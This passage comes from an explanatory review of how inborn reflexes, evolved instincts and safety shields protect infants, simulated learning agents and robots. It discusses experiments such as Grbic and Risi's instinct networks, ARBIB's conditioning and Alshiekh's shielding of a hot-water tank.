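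Being caught softly is a mild punishment, and a harder landing might have taught the babies more. Adolph argues that they were not simply trusting the experimenter, since they avoided the gaps well enough when sitting. The result still weakens the assumption that an animal will quickly learn from any danger it survives. A frog that stores a toxic insect as a bad pattern after one meal learns much faster than these babies did.

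Adolph concludes that babies learn what they can do in one posture and have to learn it again in the next. In her earlier work, babies learned not to crawl down slopes that were too steep for them, but set off down the same slopes when they began to walk. *Scientific American* reports a later experiment in which many new walkers walked straight over the edge of an adjustable cliff, even at its full height of three feet. SRCD's *Learning at the Edge of a Drop-Off* summarizes that work as showing that infants learn the limits of their own abilities rather than a general fear of heights.

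However, a 2005 study by Witherington and colleagues found that new walkers avoided the visual cliff more consistently than crawlers of the same age. Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Specific Locomotor Experiences on Infants' Avoidance Behaviour*, suspected that the conflicting findings were partly due to the methods. Babies can feel the glass on the visual cliff, and Adolph's method has an adult hovering close by and many trials in a row. They used a harness instead, and tested each of 58 crawlers and 44 walkers once at a real 75-centimeter drop and once at a tub of water.

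Among the walkers, avoidance correlated with how long they had crawled, not with how long they had walked. This suggests that some of what babies learn by crawling carries over to walking, although the study tested each baby at only one age. The babies avoided falling into the water about as well as they avoided the drop, but they explored the water more.

Babies near a drop can also use their mothers' expressions to decide whether to cross. *Decisions at the Brink* describes a well-known experiment with one-year-olds at an apparent drop of 30 centimeters, shallow enough to make them pause and look at their mothers. When the mother smiled, 74 percent of the babies crossed the glass covering it, but none crossed when she looked afraid.

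## Instincts shaped before a life begins

A goat kid can avoid a drop on its first day, before it has had time to learn to. The response evolved over many earlier generations. Simulated agents can acquire responses in the same way. An outer process, either evolution or a long phase of training, runs across many lives and fixes part of an agent's behavior before its life begins. The agent learns the rest during its life.

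The goats in the field of deadly grass inherited reflexes that their designers had written. In other experiments, the outer process starts from random networks and is guided only by a score for each life, so researchers find out which responses become fixed by running the experiment.

### An instinct network beside a learning one

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, Grbic and Risi (2020) gave a simulated agent a policy network that learns during the agent's life and an instinct network that stays fixed, both of them neural networks. The instinct network fits the strict definition of a reflex because it doesn't change during that life, although it is far more complicated than the knee-jerk reflex.

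The agent starts in the middle of a flat area with four no-go zones and has to reach one of four goals. It can sense its own position and the distance to the zones, but not the goal. At each step it loses points equal to its distance from the goal, plus another 10 if it is inside a zone. It has to discover the right goal from these rewards, so no fixed response could work for all four.

To explore, the policy network adds random noise to its movements. The instinct network produces a movement of its own, along with a number *s* between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the policy's movement gets through:

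final movement = *s* × policy's movement + (1 − *s*) × instinct's movement.

The formula applies separately to each of the two directions in which the agent can move. Suppose the policy's noisy output is 0.08 toward a zone, *s* is 0.1, and the instinct's movement is 0.05 away from the zone. The result is 0.008 − 0.045 = −0.037, so the agent moves away. When *s* is 1, the instinct has no effect.

Unlike the model lamb, which stands still when its reflex network blocks an action, this agent makes a different movement, so the instinct can steer it around a zone. But an instinct that keeps *s* near 0 over a large area would make any goal there unreachable, however well the policy learned.

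The 2020 animat model left open which action should get credit during learning. Grbic and Risi's algorithm credits the movement that the policy proposed, even when the instinct overrides it. A policy that proposes to enter a zone can therefore be rewarded for the detour that the instinct imposed, and may never learn that the zone is harmful.

### How the instinct evolves

Each generation has 480 individuals. An individual inherits the weights of its instinct network, the starting weights of its policy network and a learning rate. For each of the four goals, it practices for 2,000 steps, updates its policy once and then makes a final attempt without noise. Its fitness is the reward from the final attempts plus all the penalties from practice.

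The penalties from practice must count, because otherwise evolution could favor agents that learn quickly by blundering through the zones. The best tenth of each generation become parents, and their offspring are copies with small random changes. Offspring inherit nothing that their parents learned.

In the evolutionary run that Grbic and Risi describe in detail, the agents first evolved to avoid the zones without reaching any goal, and only later generations also reached goals. The size of the penalty explains this order, because an agent that stayed at its starting point for all 20 steps of an attempt would lose about 12.7 points, only slightly more than it would lose for a single step inside a zone.

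Grbic and Risi then compared the evolved agent with four others. Each got roughly 4,000 steps of practice and one update to its policy. The results are averages over 20 repetitions:

| Agent | Distance score (higher is better) | Steps inside a zone |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy and evolved instinct | −3.9 | 0.05 |
| Evolved policy, no instinct during evolution | −11.3 | 0.03 |
| Evolved policy, instinct removed afterward | −8.2 | 8.6 |
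| Random policy, evolved instinct | −13.7 | 33.4 |
| Random policy, no instinct | −13.3 | 75.9 |

The agent that evolved without an instinct network avoided the zones just as well as the agent with one. A separate fixed circuit was therefore not necessary for safety, because evolution could build caution into the learner's starting weights. But this agent's distance score was little better than the −12.7 it would have received by never moving, so it may have avoided the zones largely because it moved so little. Its results also varied widely between repetitions.

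Adding the instinct network let the agent stay safe and still reach the goals, probably because its avoidance of the zones could stay fixed in one network while the policy changed in the other. In a single network, every update that moves the agent toward a new goal can also disturb that avoidance.

The last three rows of the table show that the instinct looks less effective on its own. Adding it to a random policy cut the number of steps inside a zone by a little more than half, while the evolved policy without the instinct cut them by almost nine tenths. Much of the protection therefore came from inherited starting weights that learning could change. The instinct had also evolved alongside one particular kind of policy, and it worked poorly with a policy that behaved differently.

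The test was also easy because the zones never moved, the agent knew its own position, and the four goals were the same ones it had evolved with. The instinct may have captured a map of this one area rather than a general rule for avoiding hazards.

### An instinct for tasks it has not met

A year later, *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (Grbic and Risi, 2021) addressed both weaknesses. Its instinct network also receives the policy's proposed movement, so it can respond to a policy it has never worked with. Grbic and Risi also replaced evolution with a two-phase procedure that needs less computation.

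In the first phase, a policy learns to reach a goal in a world without hazards. In the second, the designers freeze that policy and put 24 hazard zones in its way. The policy ignores them and runs into them constantly, which gives the instinct network plenty of collisions to learn from. The instinct's reward at each step is

(1 − 100*h*) × *m* × progress × 15.

Here *h* is 1 if the agent is in a hazard and 0 otherwise, *m* is the share of control that the instinct leaves to the policy, and progress is how much closer the agent has come to the goal. If progress is 0.01 and the agent is safe, an instinct that leaves the policy in full control (*m* = 1) gets a reward of 0.15, while one that takes most of the control (*m* = 0.2) gets 0.03. This discourages the instinct from interfering needlessly. If the same step ends in a hazard with the policy in full control, the reward is −14.85.

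The formula as printed has two loopholes. An instinct that takes complete control sets *m* to 0, which removes all punishment, even inside a hazard. If the agent is in a hazard while moving away from the goal, two negative numbers multiply to give a large positive reward. The trained instinct reduced collisions, so neither loophole can have ruined the training. Adding separate scores for safety and progress would have closed both loopholes.

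Grbic and Risi then combined the finished instinct with random policies and gave the resulting agent two new tasks. In one, it had to press the correct one of four buttons among eight randomly placed hazards. In the other, it had to cross a grid of 20 hazards and push a box to a target. They compared this agent with one that had no prior training and with one whose single network had already practiced on the earlier task with its hazards.

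The agent with the instinct collided much less often during training than the other two. Earlier practice helped, but it did not prevent large spikes in collisions at the start of the box task, because nothing restrained the agent's random moves while it learned. The instinct made the agent more careful and slightly less successful at pressing buttons. Grbic and Risi suggest that hazards sometimes blocked its way and left it unable to move.

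It was not perfectly safe either. In the button task, the median over ten training runs was 608 collisions in about 64,500 episodes, or roughly one per hundred episodes. That is a great improvement if a collision only scratches the agent. But if the first collision destroyed the agent, and collisions were spread evenly, a typical agent would be destroyed before completing one percent of its training.

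### When learning is not worth the time

Grbic and Risi decided in advance which network would learn. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) made no such choice and asked when an outer training process produces an agent that learns at all.

In their simplest model, an agent lives for *T* turns and pulls one of two levers each turn. The safe lever always gives a reward of 0. The uncertain lever gives an average reward of *μ*, which stays the same throughout a life but is drawn anew for each life from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of *σ*ₚ. *σ*ₚ represents how much the agents' worlds differ. Individual rewards from the uncertain lever vary around *μ* with a standard deviation of *σ*ₗ. The larger *σ*ₗ is, the more pulls an agent needs to estimate *μ*.

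The agent tries the uncertain lever *n* times, estimates *μ*, and then pulls whichever lever looks better for the rest of its life. Its expected total is

−*n* + (*T* − *n*) × *g*(*n*).

The agent loses one point per trial on average, which gives the first term. The benefit per remaining turn, *g*(*n*), is the average of *μ* multiplied by the probability that the estimate comes out above zero. If no number of trials gives a positive total, the best agent has a fixed response and never touches the uncertain lever.

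Suppose both standard deviations are 1. The uncertain lever is then better in about 16 percent of lives. After one trial, the agent should switch to it only if it yielded more than 1, because such levers are usually worse. Averaged over all lives, one trial gains about 0.025 points per remaining turn. This recovers less than half of the point lost on the trial in a life of 20 turns, but almost two and a half points in a life of 100 turns.

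Working through the formula for a few cases gives the following results:

| Scatter of payments (*σ*ₗ) | Length of life | Best number of trials | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 turns | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 turns | 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 100 turns | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,000 turns | about 22 | about 25 |

Learning becomes worthwhile when a life lasts at least 41 turns if the scatter is 1, or about 370 turns if the scatter is 3. In the shorter lives, one agent in six would do better with the uncertain lever, but even that agent should not try the lever to find out.

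The most surprising part of Lange and Sprekeler's result is that a fixed response can be best even where worlds vary and learning would help, if the agent would die before it gained more from the knowledge than it lost in acquiring it. The advantage of a fixed response is more obvious where worlds never or barely vary. If *σ*ₚ were 0.3, for example, the uncertain lever would be better in fewer than one life in 2,000. The result supports the argument that Strannegård and colleagues made for the sucking reflex, and adds a threshold to it.

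Lange and Sprekeler then tested whether training would find these strategies without the formula. They used recurrent neural networks, whose changing activity serves as a memory. The outer training sets a network's weights, which stay fixed during a life, so the network can hold what it learns from its rewards only in that activity. Hundreds of networks trained under different conditions behaved much as the formula predicted. They either tried the uncertain lever and used what they found or always pulled the safe lever, even in lives where it was the worse choice, and a sharp boundary separated the conditions that produced each strategy.

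Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks under conditions close to the boundary, where learning was slightly better. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, yet some learned to explore and others stopped exploring completely. An inborn response in a single trained agent is therefore weak evidence that the response is the best one available.

A more complicated task gave similar results. The agents moved around a grid of 36 cells with three rewards. The small reward was in the same place in every life, the medium one could be in any of 5 places and the large one in any of 11. After collecting a reward, the agent returned to its starting corner. Agents trained for short lives walked to the small reward again and again. Those trained for longer lives first searched for the medium reward, and those trained for the longest lives searched for the large one. If an agent with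 a long life had little time left, it went back to the small reward, which was closer.

Agents with these strategies did worse the more their test life differed in length from the lives they had trained for, whether it was longer or shorter. Lange and Sprekeler point out that a designer who wants a robot to adapt quickly, before it damages itself, would train it for short lives, but this training favors robots that explore too little or do not learn at all.

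In the lever model, a bad pull loses the agent a point but cannot kill it. Longer lives therefore favor learning, because the loss from a trial stays the same while the agent has more time to use what it learns. This changes when a trial can be fatal. Suppose the safe lever yields 1 point per turn. A single trial of the other lever kills the agent in 10 percent of cases, and in 20 percent it reveals a steady yield of 1.2. For each remaining turn, the trial gains an average of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 points and loses 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so it lowers the agent's expected total whether its life lasts 20 turns or 20,000.

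### Evolved animals with and without learning

David Ackley and Michael Littman combined evolution and learning in a simulated world in "Interactions between Learning and Evolution" (1991). Their agents looked for plants to eat, hid in trees to escape carnivores and tried not to walk into walls. Each agent had two networks. The evaluation network, like the happiness network in Ecotwin, was inherited and did not change during life. It rated the agent's situation. The action network chose the agent's moves. It started from inherited weights, and learning then favored moves that raised the evaluation.

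The agents had no reflex network, so an inborn response had to be encoded in the starting weights of the action network, where learning could later change it.

In runs of more than three million steps, some learned behavior appeared to become inborn. Agents that learn to approach plants survive. Among their offspring, those born with a slight tendency to approach plants learn to do so faster, so selection favors them. After many generations, agents may approach plants without having to learn it. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. It does not require offspring to inherit what their parents learned.

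Ackley and Littman also found agents that were born skilled at evading carnivores but had evaluation networks badly adapted to the same danger. They called this shielding. As long as the agents fled from birth, a faulty evaluation did them no harm, so selection did not remove it. If a new carnivore appeared that the instinct did not cover, the agents might learn nothing useful about it from their evaluation networks, or even learn to approach it.

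Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest, and that learning alone did better than evolution alone. They gave no statistical tests and left out many of the settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, therefore rebuilt the world and ran each design 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps. They also tested a version in which short lists of adjustable rules replaced the neural networks. The table gives the average number of steps until the last agent died, with runs that reached the limit counted as 2,000:

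| Design | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither, with fixed random weights | 905 | not tested |

Neural agents that evolved but did not learn did slightly worse than agents that moved at random, which lasted 864 steps. The difference is too large to be due to chance. Adding evolution to learning helped by only 6 percent with neural networks and 11 percent with rule lists. Rule lists that only learned outlasted neural networks that both learned and evolved.

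These results are only weak evidence against inborn responses. Evolution has little time to act in two thousand steps, and Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo leave the search for shielding and the Baldwin effect to longer runs. A carnivore's attack also removes only a tenth of an agent's full health, so a healthy agent can survive several attacks and learn from them. A world in which the first bite killed would have been a better test of the argument that inborn responses protect agents from lethal danger.

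*Experiments in Advancing the Evolution of Artificial Animals* (Hahm, 2025) compared evolved controllers with and without learning in a world with no predators, although the animats could attack each other. Wheeled animats searched a flat plain for food and could reproduce once they had stored enough energy. No animat lived longer than 95 seconds. Whenever the population fell below 50, the program created new animats from the records of earlier ones. Hahm measured success by the share of the population that was born to other animats.

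He tested two types of neural network. In the versions that learned, each connection's strength changed during life according to the activity of the two neurons it joined, at rates set by evolution. Learning raised the share of animats born to other animats by 5 to 10 percentage points with the simpler type of network, to a peak of 57 percent, but made little or no difference with the other type. Each result is an average of only three runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

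Lange and Sprekeler's model would predict a modest benefit, because lives were short, food always looked the same, and the rules for finding it did not change between generations. Hahm also evolved animats that ran on a logical reasoning system whose beliefs could not change during life. One belief amounted to "if food is near and I eat, I will have energy". These animats started badly but over time reproduced about as successfully as those with the second type of network.

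Animats with jointed limbs hardly moved unless their networks could learn, so Hahm gave them learning networks from the start. Evolution can easily hardwire the response "drive toward food" in an animat with wheels. But when each movement requires several joints to work together, an animat may need to learn during its life before it has any useful behavior to hardwire.

### Are the deaths only moved?

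An evolved instinct, like the hares' aversion to the sea, depends on the fatal mistakes of earlier agents. A critic could say that such instincts only move deaths to earlier generations, or into a simulator, rather than preventing them.

The early losses can be very large. In Grbic and Risi's first experiment, each of the 480 individuals in a generation practiced for 8,000 steps, twice as long as the agents in the final comparison. If the first generation entered the zones as often as the random policy with no instinct, it spent about 73,000 steps inside them. The finished instinct and policy together save a later learner about 76 such steps, so it would take about 960 later learners to offset the first generation alone, and evolution continued for many more generations. If a collision during evolution did as much harm as one afterward, the method would make sense only for an instinct that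 thousands of agents would use.

Early collisions in a simulator use only computing time and need not kill the agent. Grbic and Risi's agents lost 10 points per step in a zone and continued, so a single life could supply dozens of corrections, whereas a real death supplies only one. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, a 1987 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, argues that a learning trial can help an evolutionary search almost as much as a whole new organism, with far fewer resources. That saving disappears when trials are lethal, because each one uses up an organism.

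Moving the deaths to an earlier stage is therefore acceptable when those failures harm nobody and the instinct works where failures do cause harm. The second condition is harder to meet. Grbic and Risi assumed that hazards would look the same to the agent's sensors in every task, which they could ensure in their simulator. A robot that had practiced in a simulated building with brick walls might have no response to a glass door. If the simulation leaves out a danger altogether, practicing there only postpones the first death from that danger.

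Evolving instincts directly in physical robots would fail the first condition, because hundreds of machines would have to collide with things over many generations. Natural evolution had no simulator and worked this way. A species can gain from this process if the danger lasts long enough for later generations to benefit, but the animals that died early gained nothing.

The number of remaining failures also matters. Grbic and Risi give the example of a factory robot, which must not endanger the people working beside it while it explores. An instinct that allows one collision in a hundred episodes might be good enough for a robot that bumps into soft barriers, but not for the factory robot.

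## Robots that learn from their own reflexes

An inborn reflex can protect an agent without teaching it anything. Grbic and Risi's instinct network could steer an agent around a danger zone without the policy ever learning that the zone was harmful. In other designs, the reflex also produces the signal that trains the learner.

Porr and Wörgötter's *Learning a Forward Model of a Reflex* starts from the problem that reflexes always come too late. A hand pulls back from a hot surface only after touching it. But the heat reaches the skin a moment before the touch, and a person who has learned what that warmth means can pull back in time. Similarly, in their design, a fixed reflex corrects the robot after something has gone wrong, and learning links the reflex to an earlier warning so that next time the robot acts before the mistake happens.

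### One bend in the path

Daryanavard and Porr (2022), in *Sign and relevance learning*, built a small robot of this kind to follow a black line on a canvas. It has three light sensors under each side and a camera that views the path ahead. The reflex uses only the light sensors, and compares left with right:

*E* = *K*₁(*L*₁ − *R*₁) + *K*₂(*L*₂ − *R*₂) + *K*₃(*L*₃ − *R*₃).

*L* and *R* are the darkness readings on the left and right, numbered outward from the middle. The weights *K* also increase outward, so the error *E* is larger when the robot has drifted further. *E* is 0 when the line runs midway between the two sides.

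Both wheels normally turn at 5 centimeters per second. The robot steers by adding an amount to the right wheel's speed and subtracting the same amount from the left's. That amount is the reflex's action, which is proportional to *E*, plus the action of a neural network that receives the camera image.

Suppose the weights are 1, 2 and 3, the line reads 200, and the bare canvas reads 0. The reflex changes the wheel speeds by 1 centimeter per second for every 200 units of error. When the line bends right, the bend appears in the camera image, but the untrained network does nothing useful with it, so the robot drives straight on. The line slips under the innermost sensor on the right, and *E* becomes −200. The reflex slows the right wheel to 4 centimeters per second and speeds up the left to 6, which turns the robot back toward the line. If the line had reached the outermost sensor, *E* would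 have been −600, and the reflex would have set the right wheel to 2 and the left to 8.

While *E* is not 0, the network also adjusts its connections so that the camera signals that preceded the error come to produce a right turn. At the next right bend, the network starts to steer before the line reaches a sensor. If it steers well enough, *E* stays at 0 and the reflex makes no correction.

In one recorded trial, the error jumped eight seconds after the start, returned to zero a second later, and stayed there until the end. During that second, the network's own steering built up and the robot moved about 5 centimeters.

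### The learning rule

The usual way to train such a network is gradient descent, which passes the error backward from layer to layer and changes each connection according to its share in the result. The signal can fade on the way. If each layer passed back a quarter of what it received, only about a millionth would remain after ten layers, and this robot's network has ten hidden layers between input and output. Daryanavard and Porr therefore separate the direction of a change from its size:

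change in a connection = *η* × *κ* × *s* × |*r*| × *a*.

Here *η* is the learning rate, and *a* is the activity of the neuron where the connection starts, so connections from silent neurons don't change. The factor *κ* is proportional to *E* and also reflects how strongly steering affects the error. The sign *s* is +1 or −1, depending on which way more activity in the receiving neuron would push the steering. It travels back through all the layers without fading, because its size is always 1. The relevance *r* sets the size of the change. It is the error passed back through a single layer of connections, so it doesn't fade either.

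In the rule as printed, the error enters twice, through *κ* and through *r*. An error twice as large therefore changes a connection four times as much, whereas in gradient descent it changes it twice as much. This makes comparisons at the same learning rate hard to interpret, because the two methods take steps of different sizes. It is fairer to compare each method at its own best rate, as Daryanavard and Porr did in simulation:

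| Test | Gradient descent | Sign and relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot, lowest learning rate | 333 s | 42 s |
| Real robot, highest learning rate | 32 s | 12 s |
| Simulation, layers of shrinking size, best rates | 288 steps | 37 steps |
| Simulation, layers of equal size, best rates | 64 steps | 15 steps |

The robot times come from single trials, though ten repetitions at each rate showed the same pattern. The simulation figures are averages of ten runs. The robot succeeded when its average error over 25 seconds fell below a threshold. The researchers applied this test only from the twelfth second on, so the best possible result was 12 seconds.

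The new rule's advantage came from the depth of the network. Without hidden layers the two methods are identical, but with more than 12 shrinking layers gradient descent stopped working while the new rule still worked. Both methods learned from the same reflex, so the table does not show how much learning adds to a reflex. Daryanavard and Porr (2020) tested this in an earlier paper, *Closed-loop deep learning*, which used gradient descent and included trials with the reflex alone. In simulation, learning cut the typical error from 0.05 to 0.01. The real robot spent most of its time beside the track with only its reflex, but followed the track closely after learning.

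Daryanavard and Porr (2023) describe a later version in *Prime and Modulate Learning*. It made the changes large when the error was growing and small when the robot was already recovering. At the lowest learning rate, the robot succeeded after 23 seconds, compared with 266 seconds using gradient descent. They warn that learning this fast can leave the robot stuck with a mediocre solution.

### From bumps to shadows

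ARBIB, a robot from the late 1990s, learned from its reflexes without calculating an error. In *ARBIB*, Damper, French and Scutt gave it a simulated nervous system of spiking neurons, which send brief pulses as biological neurons do. A loop of four neurons kept the robot wandering. If it bumped into something on its left or right, a hard-wired reflex for that side made it reverse while turning away.

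ARBIB learned by classical conditioning, the process Pavlov studied, in which an animal comes to respond to a signal that regularly precedes an important event. The robot's infrared sensors detected obstacles shortly before a bump, but their connections to the reflex were at first too weak to trigger it. Each bump strengthened the connections from infrared neurons that had just fired, especially if they had fired half a second earlier. After a few bumps, the infrared signal alone could make the robot withdraw. That signal could then strengthen connections from neurons that responded to changes in light, as the bump had done for the infrared neurons, so ARBIB could learn to back away from an obstacle's shadow.

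Damper and colleagues tested this by repeatedly sending a robot 5.5 centimeters wide toward a mug that stood in front of a lamp and cast a shadow. They did six runs of six trials each, and the robot kept what it had learned until the run ended. On average, the bump neurons fired less and less during a run. The intermediate neurons that received infrared signals became more active and then less so, while those that received light signals fired mostly toward the end. The neurons that triggered withdrawal also became less active, so the robot was not just replacing bumps with equally frequent retreats. It learned to pass the mug on the right in four runs and on the left in two, and different connections grew stronger depending on the side.

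The order of these changes is good evidence for a chain of conditioning from bump to infrared to shadow. Damper and colleagues do not report comparison runs in which the robot could not learn, which would make the evidence stronger. This robot also had no bumpers. Short-range infrared readings stood in for bumps, so the first link in the chain joined two infrared signals. Other versions of ARBIB had bumpers, but the researchers observed their learning only informally.

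ARBIB learned new triggers for a movement it already had, while the line-follower's network learned to steer by itself. A new trigger can be too broad. After ARBIB learned to avoid shadows, it backed away from them even when its infrared sensors detected no obstacle.

### Matching the warning to the mistake

In both robots, learning has to connect an error with a warning that came earlier. ARBIB's connections keep a short record of when they last fired. The line-follower feeds each camera signal through five filters with different delays, so a view of the bend from a moment ago reaches the network together with the error.

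Herreros-Alonso, Arsiwalla and Verschure (2017), in *A Forward Model at Purkinje Cell Synapses Facilitates Cerebellar Anticipatory Control*, show what happens without such a provision. Their model comes from experiments in which an animal hears a tone and then feels a puff of air on its eye. At first the animal blinks by reflex after the puff, but with practice it blinks just before it. They applied the model to a simulated eye that follows a moving target. With only a fixed controller, the eye lagged about 100 milliseconds behind the target, and each error signal took 50 milliseconds to arrive.

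A learning rule that ignored this delay quickly made the tracking worse, because it changed the connections that were active when the error arrived instead of the ones that had caused it. Changing the connections that were active 50 milliseconds earlier helped, and going back 70 milliseconds helped more, because the eye also needs time to move after a command. A rule with a full model of the eye's response removed almost all the lag and came close to its final performance in only about seven trials.

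Human walking seems to involve a similar division of labor. *Perceptual sensitivity supports online control, while perceptual prediction errors drive motor memory* distinguishes quick corrections, such as those after tripping, which need no practice and have no lasting effect, from learned commands, which persist for a while after the ground returns to normal.

### When the reflex has nothing left to do

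In the line-follower, a reflex that fires less and less shows that learning has succeeded, whereas the knee-jerk circuit works the same way on every tap. The robot's reflex stays connected as what Porr and Wörgötter call a fall-back. If a new track has sharper bends, the network will steer too little, the error will return, and the reflex will correct the robot while the network learns again. The reflex lets a mistake begin and then limits it, so the network is still exposed to the consequences, which a block that prevented the mistake altogether would hide.

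ARBIB probably needs its reflexes more often than the line-follower does. Its strengthened connections drift back toward their original values unless something renews them, and bumps can't renew them if the robot avoids every bump. It should therefore eventually forget, bump into something and learn again. The line-follower's connections stop changing when the error is zero.

A reflex that no longer fires does not guarantee useful behavior. Porr and Wörgötter tested their design on a robot with three collision sensors and two range finders, which detect obstacles from a distance. Most of the trained robots drove around and avoided obstacles. But some stopped in front of one, and others rocked back and forth, which prevents collisions equally well. The reflex defines only what the robot should avoid, so the designer has to add something that keeps the robot moving, such as the line-follower's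 fixed base speed.

The reflex and the learner can also work against each other. This is unlikely in the line-follower, because both reduce the same error, but it happened with the humanoid robot in *ReflexArc* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The robot wears pressure-sensitive patches, and when something hits one, a fixed program moves the body away from the contact within 10 milliseconds. In a test in which the robot's arm struck a box, the first peak of force was 34 percent lower than when the same reflex started 20 milliseconds later. But the robot also needs a learned policy to keep its balance and carry out its task. The researchers had trained that policy to stick to a planned movement, so it treated the withdrawal as an error and partly undid it.

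The solution was to hide the withdrawal from the policy. The program subtracts the reflex movement from the joint positions the policy receives and adds it back to the motor commands. Extra training discourages the policy from compensating in other ways. With these measures, the struck part stayed about 11 centimeters from the contact, compared with 7 without them. The policy still receives a signal that a contact has occurred, and it learns to step away afterward. All this learning takes place in simulation, so the robot does not learn from a real bump to avoid the next one. The complete system still touched the same obstacle again in 59 percent of trials.

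### Mistakes a robot can recover from

A robot can learn from a reflex only if it survives the mistakes that trigger the reflex. Drifting off a line is an ideal mistake to learn from because the robot is undamaged, its sensors show which way to turn, and a late correction still works. A robot can't learn this way from falling off an edge, because no wheel movement can bring it back once it has tipped over. If a mistake is only sometimes fatal, a robot that needs fewer mistakes to learn has a better chance of surviving.

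A designer can sometimes make a fatal error recoverable by triggering the reflex earlier. If a sensor detects an edge just ahead of the wheels and the reflex stops the robot in time, each stop can train a neural network that processes camera images to turn the robot away sooner. The reflex must be able to save the robot on its own before learning can improve on it.

Even the line-follower can make a mistake that its reflex cannot correct. If it overshoots a bend so far that all six light sensors are over bare canvas, the left and right readings match and *E* is 0, just as when the robot is centered, so the reflex does not turn it back and the network receives no correction. A low error is therefore good evidence of learning only if someone also checks where the robot went, as Daryanavard and Porr did in 2020 by tracing its path.

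The reflex also limits what the network learns. The robot learns to steer earlier but not to choose a different route. Daryanavard and Porr acknowledge that their method cannot produce sophisticated planning, and they suggest adding a slower reinforcement learner for that.

The network also learns the reflex's faults. If dirt made one light sensor read too dark, the error *E* would be zero only when the robot was slightly off center, and the network would learn to keep it there. If someone swapped the left and right sensors, the reflex would turn the robot left at a right bend, and the network would learn to turn left as soon as the camera showed the bend. The robot would leave the line, all its light sensors would read bare canvas, and *E* would fall to zero.

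## Blocking dangerous actions in standard reinforcement learning

When a mistake would wreck a robot or injure someone, designers can add a program that blocks dangerous actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a program a shield and defines it as a module that modifies or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. The reflex network of the 2021 lamb fits this definition closely, although the two lines of research use different terms.

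Researchers have recently tried to make such blocks easier to build and less dependent on people. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that computes a block for a simulated world in three steps of an ordinary training script. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a second learning agent that takes over from a robot's policy when its exploration becomes unsafe or unproductive, with a person as backup. Both papers develop ideas that researchers were testing around 2017, and those earlier experiments show in detail how a block affects a learner.

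### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 47 papers on methods that guarantee safety both during training and afterward. They sorted the methods by what happens to a forbidden action. All of them need a safety function:

*φ*(*s*, *a*) = 1 if the program has verified that action *a* is safe in situation *s*, and 0 otherwise.

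A value of 0 means the program has not verified that the action is safe, so it sometimes blocks harmless actions. If its model of the world is right, it will never permit an unsafe one.

Action masking removes the forbidden actions before the agent chooses. The remaining probabilities grow in proportion so that they again add up to 1:

new probability of *a* = *φ*(*s*, *a*) × old probability of *a* / total old probability of all permitted actions.

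Suppose a goat's policy gives walking a probability of 50 percent, resting 30 percent and eating red grass 20 percent. If eating is masked, the goat walks 62.5 percent of the time and rests 37.5 percent. Under the lamb's decision rule, the goat would still choose the grass 20 percent of the time and then do nothing for that tick. Masking is a negative reflex that acts before the choice. Programmers also use masking where no action is dangerous. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) applies it to the many constraints on how a factory can divide up assembly work.

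Action replacement lets the agent choose freely, but substitutes a safe action if the choice is forbidden. The substitute can be a random permitted action, in which case the goat walks 60 percent of the time and rests 40 percent. It can also come from a fixed fail-safe controller, and if that controller always selects walking, the goat walks 70 percent of the time. The lamb in the stream needed this fail-safe kind of replacement, which combines a negative reflex with a positive one.

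Action projection replaces a forbidden action with the closest permitted one. It suits actions that vary continuously, such as steering. Suppose a robot can steer up to 10 degrees either way, but only up to 4 degrees is safe on a narrow bridge. If its policy proposes 8 degrees to the right, projection reduces the angle to 4, while a fail-safe controller might steer straight ahead. Krasowski and colleagues also devised a form of masking for continuous actions, which scales the full range down to the safe range. This reduces 8 degrees to 3.2, but it also reduces angles that were already safe, such as 2 degrees to 0.8.

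Projection has no exact counterpart among reflexes, because a reflex's action depends only on the stimulus, while a projected action also depends on what the policy proposed. Grbic and Risi's instinct network is closer to projection, since it blends its own movement with the policy's. Projection also tends to leave the agent at the edge of what is safe. Krasowski and colleagues found that a few unsafe proposals in a row could quickly leave the agent with very few permitted actions.

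### A block derived from a rule

The designers of the goats' field decided which grass each gene would block, whereas with shielding, a designer states a rule about outcomes and an algorithm works out which actions to forbid.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a hot-water tank. A learner controls the inflow valve and must learn to keep the water warm with as little energy as possible. The tank holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 liters per second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch.

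A simple reflex that closed the valve at 99 liters could come too late, because a valve that has just opened has to stay open for three seconds. In that time it can let in 6 liters, possibly with nothing flowing out. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters. Similarly, a valve that has just closed has to stay closed while up to 3 liters drain away, so the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 liters. Between these limits, the learner can experiment freely.

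The algorithm finds such limits by treating the problem as a game. One player controls the valve, and the other picks the worst flow rates that the description of the tank permits. For the tank, this game has 602 states. The algorithm finds every state from which the first player can keep to the rule forever, whatever the second does. The shield then permits only actions that are sure to lead to another such state. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield forbids no more than it must, given the description. But if a worn valve let in 3 liters per second, the water could rise from 93 liters to 102 before the valve could close.

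They make the same point about planning ahead with the example of a car heading for a cliff. A car traveling at 20 meters per second that can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop, so a block that acted only at the edge would be too late. On the cliff grid, blocking the last step was enough only because the agent could stop at once.

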